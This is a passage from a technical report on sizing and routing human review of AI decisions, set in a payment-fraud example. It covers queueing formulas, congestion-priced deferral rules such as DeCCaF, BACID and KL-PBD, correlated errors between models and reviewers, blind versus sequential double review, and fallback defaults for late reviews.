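mean wait = P(wait) / (*Nμ* − *λ*)

In the running example, *a* is 8 and *N* is 10, which makes *A* about 2,136 and *B* about 1,479. The chance of waiting is therefore 1,479/3,615, or 41%. Dividing by the spare capacity of 20 cases an hour gives a mean wait of about 1.2 minutes, counting the cases that don't wait at all. Other arrival rates give:

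| Deferred cases an hour | Utilisation | Share that wait | Mean wait | Share waiting over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60% | 10% | 9 seconds | under 0.1% |
| 80 | 80% | 41% | 1.2 minutes | 1.5% |
| 90 | 90% | 67% | 4 minutes | 13% |
| 95 | 95% | 83% | 10 minutes | 36% |
| 99 | 99% | 96% | 58 minutes | 82% |

If reviewers can handle 100 cases an hour, the queue grows without limit when cases arrive at that rate or faster. An increase from 80 to 95 cases an hour adds less than a fifth to the work but cuts spare capacity from 20 cases an hour to five, which makes the average wait four times as long for cases that have to wait. Cases are also twice as likely to have to wait, so the mean wait across all cases is eight times as long.

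A more cautious routing rule can therefore get fewer cases reviewed in time. Suppose a review is useful only if it starts within ten minutes. At 80 deferrals an hour, about 79 reviews start in time. At 95 an hour, only about 61 do, if reviewers still work through expired cases in turn. Dropping expired cases would reduce the loss, because reviewers would stop spending time on them.

Slightly underestimating the handling time has a similar effect. If cases take 7.2 minutes on average, as *PixSim*'s figures imply, the mean wait at 80 cases an hour would be about 15 minutes instead of 1.2.

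*SARC* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents, applies the same formula to actions that an agent refers to a person. It concludes that the escalation rule and the staffing have to be set together, and that review is ineffective if the average wait is longer than the time available to undo the action. This test is lenient because it uses the average. With a ten-minute limit, 95 cases an hour would just pass, although more than a third of them would wait longer than that.

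### What Erlang C assumes

The formula describes a long-run average under these assumptions:

- Cases arrive independently of each other at a constant average rate (a Poisson process).
- Handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few long ones.
- All reviewers are equally fast, and any of them can take any case.
- Cases wait in a single queue, in order of arrival, and none leaves before its review.

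The assumption that cases arrive independently is probably the weakest of these for a deferral system. If a fraud ring tries a new trick or a software update changes a data field, the model's confidence drops on many payments at once. Real waits would then be longer than those in the table.

The effect of handling times is easier to calculate. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) treats a team as one server and uses a standard result that splits the mean wait into three factors: *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) for congestion, (1 + *v*)/2 for variability, and the average handling time, where *v* is the variance of handling times divided by the square of their mean. If handling times follow an exponential distribution, as Erlang C assumes, *v* and the variability factor are both 1. For other distributions, a common approximation for several servers is to multiply the Erlang C wait by the variability factor.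 If every case took exactly six minutes, the factor would be one half. If 95% of cases took four minutes and 5% took 44, the average would still be six minutes, but the factor would be about 1.6, and the mean wait would be 1.9 minutes instead of the 1.2 minutes for exponential handling times.

Bartolucci and Vivo study long cases because AI can create them. A person checking an AI's draft usually finishes quickly, but an error that gets past the check may come back as a complaint or a repair. The average time per task can therefore fall while the queue gets longer. AI relieves an overloaded team only if checking plus expected rework takes less human time than doing the task by hand. Their model also implies that a busy reviewer will rationally check fewer drafts and spend less time on each, since every extra minute delays everyone else in the queue. The routing methods below omit this effect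 and treat a reviewer's accuracy as independent of the queue.

### Square-root staffing and pooling

A team ten times as large doesn't need ten times as much slack. Random fluctuations in the load grow roughly with its square root, because independent ups and downs partly cancel out. Van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, review the staffing rule that follows from this:

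*N* = *a* + *β*√*a*

The number *β* sets the quality of service. For the ten reviewers, *a* is 8 and the slack is 2, so *β* is about 0.7. If the company grew tenfold, the load would be 80, and keeping *β* the same would require about six extra reviewers, for a team of 86. About 40% of cases would still wait, but only for 24 seconds on average, and the reviewers would be busy 93% of the time. Ten separate teams of ten would need 100 people to do the same work, with longer waits.

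Splitting a team lengthens waits. If each of the ten reviewers had a private queue of eight cases an hour, the mean wait would be 24 minutes, because cases would pile up for one reviewer while another sat idle. Two teams of five, perhaps one for account takeovers and one for scams, would have a mean wait of 3.3 minutes. The specialists would have to be accurate or fast enough to justify the longer wait. A routing rule that always chooses the best reviewer for a case splits the pool in the same way.

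The square-root rule underestimates the slack needed when demand is less predictable than a Poisson process. *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) studies how to adapt the rule for such demand. If the average hourly load varies by 20% from day to day, a load of 80 has a day-to-day standard deviation of 16 reviewers, on top of a random fluctuation of about nine. Pooling doesn't cancel the daily variation, because that variation affects all cases together.

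Hiring also can't keep up with steady compound growth. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proves that if review work compounds while capacity grows linearly, the team is eventually overloaded, and that extra capacity delays this only logarithmically. For example, if deferrals start at 80 an hour and grow by 5% a month, 10 reviewers reach their limit in under five months, 20 in about 19 months and 40 in about 33. Each doubling of the team adds the same 14 months. Halving the growth rate roughly doubles the time any team lasts. *Flow-by-Flow* is mainly about floods of submissions and proposes attaching a cost to each one. A company that routes its own cases can also defer fewer of them when reviewers are busy.

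### Adding a congestion price to the rule

Every deferred case delays the ones behind it, and the congestion price is the expected cost of that delay. At a steady 80 cases an hour, one more case waits about 1.2 minutes but adds roughly ten minutes to the combined wait of the others. At 95 an hour, it adds nearly four hours. If holding up a payment costs $2 an hour in annoyed customers and lost sales, the congestion price is about 34 cents at 80 cases an hour and $7.50 at 95.

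With *Q* for the congestion price, the comparative rule becomes: defer when

*E* × (*h* − *m*) > *R* + *Q*

A $4 review of the suspected account takeover has an expected gain of $10. The payment goes to a reviewer when the queue is empty and *Q* is close to zero. If the queue is full and *Q* is $8, the review costs $12 in total, which is more than the expected gain, so the payment stays with the model.

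Saving money this way leads to more errors. If the price keeps ten such payments with the model during a busy hour, the system makes one more error on average, which costs $100, but avoids $40 of reviewing and $80 of delay. A customer whose payment the model wrongly blocks at a busy time would have had a better chance of approval at a quieter time, and may reasonably find that unfair. The company can exempt cases where the law requires a human decision, but then it has to keep enough reviewer capacity for them.

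Wu and colleagues reach a similar rule without a waiting line. They prove that when each decision-maker's long-run share of the work is fixed, the best policy gives each case to whoever has the highest expected accuracy minus a "shadow price", which is higher for those in greater demand. To find the shadow price, the system keeps a running score for each decision-maker. If the reviewers' target share is 8%, their score rises by 0.92 each time they get a case and falls by 0.08 each time they don't, but never below zero. A high score makes the system less likely to defer the next case to them. This keeps their workload near the target over time, but the target doesn't change if three reviewers are out sick.

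### Assigning a batch of cases

DeCCaF, the method in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, sets a separate limit on the number of cases each analyst can handle in a given period. One model estimates the probability of fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to be right on each case. The second model learns from records in which only one analyst judged each case. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once within these limits.

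Assigning cases as a batch, rather than one at a time, matters when good analysts are scarce. Suppose two cases remain, and Ana and Ben can each take one. Ana has a 0.95 probability of being right on the first case and 0.94 on the second, while Ben's probabilities are 0.90 and 0.70. Giving Ana the first case because she is better at it leaves Ben with the second, for 1.65 expected correct decisions. Giving Ben the first and Ana the second yields 1.84.

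The tests used alerts from a dataset of one million synthetic bank-account applications, modelled on real ones, and teams of nine synthetic analysts. They covered six scenarios with different alert rates and error costs, each with 25 variations. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, roughly its margin over an earlier method that fills each analyst's quota case by case. Compared with random assignment, the reduction was about 13%, calculated from the published averages. DeCCaF did significantly better than the earlier method in five scenarios. In the sixth, the result was inconclusive, and the model of the analysts didn't identify which of their decisions were likely to be right.

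These results are more about who should get a case than how many cases to defer. To test the assignments, the experiments split the alerts about equally among the nine analysts and the model, whereas in practice the model could handle any number of them. DeCCaF also defines capacity as the number of cases per batch and doesn't account for waiting time. If a batch covers an hour, some payments wait nearly an hour before they are assigned to anyone. The method would suit account applications, which can wait a few hours, better than card payments.

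### Reading the price from the queue

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, use the length of the review queue to decide which posts to defer to human reviewers. They cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts a month for each reviewer. The model first decides whether each post stays up, and may also add it to the queue. A wrong decision keeps doing harm until a reviewer reverses it or people stop viewing the post.

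Platforms typically send reviewers the posts whose estimated harm falls between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng point out that a post near the borderline isn't always the one most worth reviewing. Suppose posts of one type are equally likely to do 1 unit of harm or 1 unit of good, so the expected loss from leaving them up is half a unit. Posts of another type have an 80% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 20% chance of doing 20 units of harm. The model leaves these up because they do good on average, but the expected loss is 4 units, eight times as much.

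The BACID algorithm estimates the loss that reviewing a post could prevent by multiplying the post's expected loss per period by its lifetime. It defers the post to human review if this loss, scaled by a weight, exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. A post with a scaled loss of six, for example, joins the queue when five similar posts are waiting but not when seven are. Because the threshold rises as the queue grows, the rule adjusts to a surge in posts or a missing reviewer without forecasting either.

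Lykouris and Weng measure performance by regret, the average loss above that of an idealised plan with the same limited capacity that reviews admitted posts immediately. If the model or the reviewers work alone, regret can grow in proportion to the longest lifetime of a post. With BACID, it grows at most with the square root of that lifetime, so if posts last 100 times as long, the bound on regret rises about tenfold. No deterministic policy can do better than square-root growth. The guarantee holds when arrivals and staffing change over time, but it assumes that reviewers always see a post's true harm.

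### KL-PBD and its moving threshold

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, present KL-PBD, a method for systems in which a language model answers questions and can pass them to a pool of experts. When a question arrives, the method looks at the number of questions already in the queue and the model's confidence level. Each round has a cost:

cost = holding cost × questions waiting + review cost (if deferred) + error cost (if the model answers and is wrong)

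Let *M* be the full marginal cost of deferring, meaning the review cost plus the expected increase in future costs from lengthening the queue. The best policy defers a question when the model's accuracy at that confidence level is below

threshold = 1 − *M* / error cost

This is Chow's rule with a price, *M*, that depends on how full the queue is. At the running example's prices, *M* is $4 when the queue is empty and $12 when it is full, so the threshold falls from 0.96 to 0.88 as the queue fills. KL-PBD calculates *M* by working backwards from the last round.

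The method starts without knowing how accurate the model is at each confidence level and learns this from the experts' answers. Its regret is its extra loss compared with a policy that knows the accuracies from the start and faces the same queue. Let *K* be the number of confidence levels and *T* the number of rounds. If every accuracy is at least *γ* away from the threshold, regret grows no faster than *K* log *T* / *γ*. Otherwise it grows no faster than √(*KT*), ignoring logarithmic factors. In both cases, the extra loss per question shrinks towards zero. Saketos and colleagues also prove lower bounds showing that no method can do much better in general.

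The tests of KL-PBD used two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and NuminaMath) and a set of medical exam questions (MedMCQA). Small Qwen language models answered each question 20 times, and the share of matching answers served as the confidence score. On the medical questions, the larger of the two main models was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. After 100,000 questions, KL-PBD's regret on the medical set was about 100, compared with 2,579 for a version that treated the confidence score as accurate and 7,610 for a learning method that ignored the queue. On NuminaMath, however, the version that treated the score as accurate had lower regret than standard KL-PBD (232 versus 424), because the score was already informative. A less cautious variant, KL-PBD+, had lower regret than both, at 108.

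Accounting for the queue of deferred questions reduced regret only when questions had to wait for an expert. When experts answered every deferred question before the next arrived, KL-PBD+, which accounts for the queue, had the same regret as its counterpart that ignores it. When an expert was free in only a fifth of rounds, methods that ignored the queue had more than 200 times the regret of KL-PBD+.

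Another set of simulations measures how congestion pricing affects accuracy. As the holding cost rose from 0.005 to 0.5 per question per round, the average queue shrank from 2.8 questions to 0.2, the deferral rate fell from 50% to 23%, and accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.1%. At the highest holding cost, keeping one question waiting for one round costs a quarter as much as an error, so few companies would set it that high.

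### How a system becomes falsely confident

A system that learns the correct answer only for cases it defers to reviewers can stop learning too early. Suppose the model is right on 80% of a certain kind of payment, and the first five that reviewers check all happen to be correct. The chance of this is about one in three. A system that uses the raw average estimates 100% accuracy and stops deferring such payments, so it gets no further evidence to correct the estimate. An underestimate does get corrected, because the system keeps deferring these payments and learning from the reviewers' answers.

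Saketos and colleagues saw this failure in a version of their method that used plain averages. Over 100 runs with one of the models on NuminaMath, its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658, and the runs that deferred less tended to do worse. KL-PBD avoids the problem by using a lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate that stays low until there is enough evidence. In a run of 100,000 rounds, the bound is only 6% after five correct answers out of five, and it takes 342 correct answers in a row to reach the 96% threshold. At six minutes each, those answers would take 34 hours to review for one confidence level, which is why the less cautious variant did better.

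Lykouris and Weng's learning version of BACID handles the same problem differently, with a special queue that reviewers serve first. When the system is unsure whether posts of some type should stay up by default, it puts one of them in this queue. The queue holds only one post at a time, so learning can't crowd out ordinary reviews. Lykouris and Weng prefer this to setting aside reviewers for labelling, because those reviewers might sit idle while the main queue grows.

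Payments are a partial exception, because disputes eventually reveal some of the fraud that a fraud model approved. The model is most likely to become overconfident about the payments it blocks, because those produce no disputes.

### Reviewers who are always right

KL-PBD treats experts as always correct, so it would misroute suspected scams as Chow's original rule does. The model is 60% accurate on these cases, far below even the full-queue threshold of 0.88, so KL-PBD would defer them to reviewers whenever there was room. With a long queue, each of these nearly useless reviews would cost the company $12 instead of $4.

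Reviewers' errors also distort the system's estimate of the model's accuracy. On regular purchases the model is right 97% of the time and the reviewers 95%. If their errors are independent, they agree on about 92% of these purchases. A system that treats the reviewers' verdicts as the truth will therefore estimate the model's accuracy at 92%. That is below the empty-queue threshold of 96%, so the system will keep sending these purchases to reviewers, who are less accurate than the model. Chargebacks or a second opinion on a sample of cases would expose the mistake. Of the three methods, DeCCaF is the most realistic in this respect because it estimates each analyst's accuracy.

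None of the three lets accuracy depend on the queue. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models a similar system, lists its assumption of perfect, constant human service as a limitation and suggests letting reviewers become slower or less accurate as the backlog grows. If a long queue lowered the reviewers' accuracy on takeovers from 90% to 85%, the gain from a review would drop from $10 to $5, just above the $4 it costs. The congestion price would then have to include both the delay and the errors that hurry causes in other cases.

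KL-PBD also assumes that the model's accuracy at each confidence level never changes. Once its estimate for a level is certain enough, the system stops deferring those cases even when the queue is empty. If accuracy later declines (reliability drift, covered in a later section), only continued sampling would reveal it, however cautious the system was at the start.

### What to do with idle reviewers

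Each reviewer costs $40 an hour, so the fifth of the team's capacity that goes unused costs $80 an hour. Whether that spare capacity is worth the money depends mostly on deadlines. With nine reviewers instead of ten, the mean wait would rise from 1.2 minutes to 3.9. If delay cost only $2 an hour for each waiting payment, the tenth reviewer would save about $7 an hour, less than the $40 they cost, and the company should do without them.

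Now suppose a payment gets a default decision if no review starts within ten minutes, and that the default is right 60% of the time, compared with 90% for reviewers. Each late case then costs $30 in expected errors. Nine reviewers would miss the limit on about 9.9 cases an hour, ten on 1.2 and eleven on 0.1. The tenth reviewer would save about $260 an hour, well above the $40 a reviewer costs, but the eleventh would save only about $31. Ten is therefore the right number if demand is steady, and only surges or absences could justify more.

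Reviewers can also do useful work with their reserve capacity, but the test cases, random payments and unaided practice suggested earlier would together use all of it unless the random payments also served as practice. If this work went into the ordinary queue and raised utilisation to 99%, deferred cases would wait nearly an hour on average.

How long deferred cases wait depends mostly on the order in which reviewers do their work. If reviewers turn to audits and practice only when no deferred case is waiting, and finish what they are doing before taking a new case, the mean wait for a deferred case is only about three minutes, even if all ten are busy every minute. If they can put an audit aside as soon as a deferred case arrives, the mean wait stays near 1.2 minutes. Test cases have to look like real ones, so they must wait in the same queue, but four an hour would raise the mean wait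 only to 1.9 minutes. Reviewers should probably still have some idle time, since it also gives them a rest.

The DeCCaF paper suggests another use of reviewers' time, assigning each analyst some cases at random. A system that identifies the best analyst will send them the hardest cases, which can make their error rate look worse than a weaker colleague's. Random cases allow a fair comparison and supply fresh data for retraining. Random assignment takes no extra time if someone had to review the cases anyway, but some cases will go to an analyst who is not the best choice.

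Reviewers who audit only in their spare time will drop the audits first when they get busy. If the model starts failing and defers more cases, they therefore lose the checks that could show what has gone wrong. A company can protect a minimum number of audits by putting a few ahead of deferred cases, much as Lykouris and Weng do with their special queue. Two audits an hour would use 2% of the team's capacity and produce 16 independent checks in an eight-hour shift, enough to reveal a collapse in accuracy within a day but not a slow decline.

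## Redundancy and shared errors

Redundancy means having more than one person or model able to catch the same error, as when an auditor rechecks a decision. It can greatly reduce the number of missed errors if the checkers' misses are independent. Two such checkers who each miss 5% of frauds would both miss only 0.25% of them. Out of 10,000 frauds, one checker would let 500 through and the pair would let through 25.

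Misses are rarely independent. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two miss rates and *r* the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both checkers always miss the same frauds. Then

joint miss rate = *p*₁ × *p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With both miss rates at 5% and *r* at 0.3, this gives 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.0475, or about 1.7%. The pair misses about 168 out of 10,000 frauds, nearly seven times as many as if their errors were independent.

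The second check still catches about two-thirds of the frauds that the first checker missed, and correlation removes only 30% of its benefit. A shop that wants to lose less money may hardly notice the difference, but an organisation that relies on almost no fraud getting through would badly underestimate its risk if it ignored the correlation.

The errors of two checkers who never communicate can easily have a correlation of 0.3. Suppose nine in ten frauds are easy and each checker misses 1% of them, while the rest are hard and each checker misses 41%. Each checker then misses 5% of all frauds. The share of frauds missed by both checkers is 17% among the hard ones and 1.7% overall.

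### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the majority answer is used. Software engineers once hoped that versions written this way would make errors independently. The classic test is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million random cases.

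Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the others were right on more than 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if failures had been independent (a figure calculated from the published test statistic). On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Using programmers from separate campuses didn't prevent shared faults, since all the ones Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared at both. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

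Knight and Leveson limited their claim to this one small program, and said that N-version programming might still work, only less well than the theory predicted. Supporters of the method objected anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers complained that some critics had described their work inaccurately.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. The agents used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of their programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of those programs failed on 429 of a million cases, compared with an expected 115. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

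Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, so the rest must have failed about 416 times each on average, slightly more than the average single program. Voting removed failures that only one program in a group had, but not those that programs shared. A buyer who picked three programs at random would therefore have had about a one in three chance of paying for three and gaining little.

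### Shared errors among language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made similar measurements on more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, which suggests that errors may become more correlated as models improve.

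*r* measures whether two models are wrong on the same questions, not whether they give the same wrong answer. If the only answers are "fraud" and "legitimate", two models that are both wrong on a question always agree, so only *r* matters. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured *r* for 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average was 0.46 on a mixture of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one.

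If fraud models behaved like this, two that each miss 5% would jointly miss 2.4% at an *r* of 0.46. Buying both from the same developer would raise the joint miss rate to 2.8%, since *r* within a family of models was 0.53 on the mixed tests. However, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between same-family and other pairs on estimation questions. Using a second vendor therefore seems to make errors somewhat more independent, but much less so than having separate vendors might suggest.

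For three or more checkers, the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often all of them fail. Suppose three models each miss 50 frauds out of 1,000, and every pair has 20 misses in common. Those could be the same 20 frauds, which all three miss, or a different 20 for each pair, in which case every fraud is caught by at least one model. Chen found that 67 models were all wrong on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about two and a half times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems, and mistakes in the answer key could also make all the models appear wrong. The work is also a preprint by a single author at a company. Whatever the true rate, it limits the accuracy of any vote or routing rule that picks one of the models' answers, because the rule can't be right when they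 are all wrong.

Majority votes among models are often right less often than at least one of the models is. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so they often outvoted the models that were right.

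Prompting the same model differently doesn't make its errors much more independent either. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Votes among three or five programs achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% of it when one model wrote them all. Prompts that asked for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest ones a program has to accept, and unusual cases like these are where people most want a second check.

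*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The gap may be smaller than it looks. Part of the models' correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction, and the human range comes from other research.

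### How people and models come to share errors

A reviewer who sees the model's answer first may copy its mistakes. In the earlier example of automation bias, showing reviewers the model's recommendations raises *r* from 0 to about 0.49, roughly the correlation between two language models.

Hiding one checker's answer from the other doesn't help if both rely on the same faulty record. Suppose a software update fills in the customer's home address wherever the delivery address is missing. The model approves a purchase because it appears to be going to the usual address, and an analyst who reads the same record will approve it too. A phone call to the customer could expose the error. The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches has the same weakness if both people work from the same blurred photograph.

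The third route is harder to notice. A company often trains its model on reviewers' past decisions because those are the labels it has. If analysts used to approve a certain type of scam, the model learns to approve it too. An analyst who checks the model will then find nothing wrong, and the agreement rate will be high despite the shared error. The company can reduce the problem by training and testing the model on actual outcomes where they are known, such as whether the cardholder disputed the payment.

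Kim and colleagues found the same problem when one model grades another. The grader accepts wrong answers when it makes the same mistakes, so it overrates models weaker than itself. The researchers recommend checking the grades against correct answers for each pair of grader and model.

### Blind and sequential review

In blind double review, the second reviewer judges a case without knowing the first reviewer's verdict, while in sequential review the second reviewer sees that verdict. Breast screening offers the best data on the difference, because in many countries two people read each mammogram.

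Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1.1 million women in England, where a third reader or a group settles disagreements between the first two readers. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending her first screening, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader saw no reason for a recall, whether the second could see the decision made no difference. The second readers seem to have been reluctant to overrule a recall, and a recall that both readers support can go ahead without a third opinion.

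| | Blind | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Readers disagreed | 3.57% | 3.37% |
| Women recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Cancers found | 0.88% | 0.86% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |

For every 1,000 women, blind reading had two more disagreements to settle and two fewer recalls, with about the same number of cancers found. This looks favourable, but the study was observational and most centres used only one method. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blind. They made their decisions before the second reader did, so the second reader's decision can't have influenced them, and differences between the centres must explain part of the result.

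Blinding mattered more in a Dutch study, cited by Cooper and colleagues, that had no arbitration. Blind reading found 83% of cancers, compared with 76% for sequential reading, but it also led to more biopsies in healthy women. So the benefit of blinding depends on what happens when reviewers disagree. If any alarm leads to a recall, independent reading produces more detections and more false alarms. Arbitration can remove some of the false alarms, but it requires a third opinion.

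Even a good second reader adds a lot of work for each extra cancer found. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a second reading of 99,013 mammograms found 82 cancers beyond the first reader's 616, or one for about every 1,200 extra readings. It also led to 612 more recalls. The MASAI trial reduced the number of second readings by reserving them mostly for the riskiest examinations.

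Whether double review saves the payment company money depends on how correlated the reviewers' errors are. Suppose two reviewers are each right on 90% of deferred payments, and a third, who is right on 80% of the disputed ones, settles disagreements. If the first two make independent errors, the error rate falls from 10% to 4.6%, which saves $5.40 on a $100 payment and costs $4.72 in extra reviews. If *r* is 0.3, the error rate falls only to 6.2%, which saves $3.78 and costs $4.50, so the company loses money. It would also need about 20 reviewers instead of ten to keep waits similar.

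### Sagan's argument that redundancy can reduce safety

A shared error can make a second check less useful than expected. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that an additional check can even make a system less safe. In his 2004 article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, he responded to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and described three ways extra guards could backfire.

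Redundancy can fail through common-cause failure, in which a single cause defeats several checks. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of a DC-10 airliner whose backup hydraulic lines all ran through the part of the fuselage that an accident destroyed. Sagan goes further and argues that a new component can itself be the cause. A second engine protects an aircraft if the first one stops, but it could also catch fire and bring the aircraft down. Likewise, a new guard might be working for the attackers. At a payment company, every added reviewer has an account that a criminal could get into by bribery or hacking, and every added model gives another supplier access to customers' data.

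People may also check less carefully because they expect others to check too, which Sagan called social shirking. More than 100 people took part in reviews of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, and it still crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, although the crash alone can't show this.

Finally, operators may take more risks because they feel protected, as drivers may do when they wear seat belts. Wrongly assuming that checks fail independently makes this worse. If a company thinks a second check has cut its miss rate from 5% to 0.25%, it might accept 20 times as many risky payments and expect the same losses. With *r* at 0.3, its losses would be almost seven times as high as before it added the check.

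Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect one another but showed how much the conclusion depends on an assumption. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn replaced the subtraction with multiplication by 0.85 or 0.95. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, calculated from those assumptions:

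| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn thought multiplication more plausible, since experienced organisations wouldn't employ large guard forces if six guards were useless. He also pointed out that extra people can make new protections possible, such as a rule that nobody handles a critical task alone. But no public data showed which curve was right, so he recommended testing with mock attacks. Seeded test cases can serve the same purpose for reviewers.

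Other replies were less sympathetic. Ghaffarzadegan reports that Yellman thought Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls, and that Apostolakis doubted whether adding guards counts as redundancy, since a single guard may not be able to do the whole job. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, see redundancy as one reason these organisations have few accidents. However, the summary in *High reliability organizations* (2019) specifies multiple independent channels, and Sagan doubted that independence.

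Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a guard force that grows whenever people feel unsafe, in *How a System Backfires*. Common-cause failure made the system backfire, and shirking made this worse. Risk-taking did no harm by itself, but made the system more vulnerable to common-cause failure. The simulation tests whether Sagan's reasoning is consistent, but can't show how strong these effects are in real organisations.

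An added check is therefore most likely to help when the new checker has different information, works blind and is personally responsible for a result that someone measures. The company also has to measure the actual gain before relying on it to take more risk. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments can't establish independence at the extreme reliability that aircraft software needs. A fraud team can test independence more easily. Among 1,000 known frauds, two checkers with 5% miss rates would jointly miss two or three if they were independent and about 17 if *r* were 0.3. With 160 seeded cases a week, the company could distinguish between these two outcomes in about six weeks.

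### Four ways to add a check

Designs for a second check differ mostly in which shared errors they leave in place.

| Design | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | One person's slips, tiredness, ignorance or dishonesty | Mistakes from common training or a faulty record |
| Two different models | One model's peculiar errors or a bad update from one supplier | Errors common to most models, or caused by shared data |
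| Model, then person | Doubtful cases where the person knows or can find out more | Confident errors, which never reach the person, and wrong answers the person copies |
| Random audit of accepted cases | Any kind of error an auditor can recognise, including confident ones | Nearly all individual errors, because the sample is small |

Of these, only a second model can cheaply check every case. In the running example, the first model decides 920 payments an hour and gets 46 wrong. A second, equally accurate model, with *r* at 0.46, would disagree with it on about 47 payments and expose 24 of those errors. Both models would get the other 22 wrong, so those errors would go undetected. Disagreement is a good signal for routing because the first model is wrong on half of the disputed payments, compared with 5% of all the payments it decides. But the reviewers can take only 20 more cases an hour,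 so to review all 47 the company would have to hire more people or stop deferring some of the payments on which the first model has low confidence.

An audit of ten accepted payments an hour would find one error every two hours, even if the auditors missed nothing, so it hardly reduces the number of errors directly. It is useful because a random sample includes payments that both models were confident about, which no other design in the table would send to a person. One error found this way can reveal a whole category of them, which the company can then fix or route to reviewers. The auditor must be able to recognise the error, so for at least some of the sample the auditor should phone the customer instead of rereading the record the models used.

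## What happens when the person or the model does not answer

Deferring a case only helps if somebody gets to it. The fallback is what the system does when the intended decision-maker, human or model, is unavailable or late, for example because a reviewer is ill or a model is offline. If a company hasn't chosen a fallback, its fallback is whatever the software does when a timer runs out.

### Defaults for a late reviewer

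If a deferred payment reaches its deadline and no reviewer has looked at it, the company has five options:

| Default | What happens to the payment | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the model's answer | The company approves or blocks it, whichever the score favours | The model is least reliable on these cases |
| Hold the case | It stays pending until a reviewer is free | The customer waits and the queue grows |
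| Stop in a safe state | The company cancels it before any money moves | The customer has to start again, or buys elsewhere |
| Apply a simpler rule | Small payments from known customers go through and others don't | The rule is crude and fraudsters can learn it |
| Pass it to another person | A supervisor or a second team takes it | The second person may be just as busy |

The simpler rule can also be an older way of working. When some of its AI agents failed in February 2025, the customer-service software company Zendesk (2025) sent people contacting its own support team to an ordinary web form.

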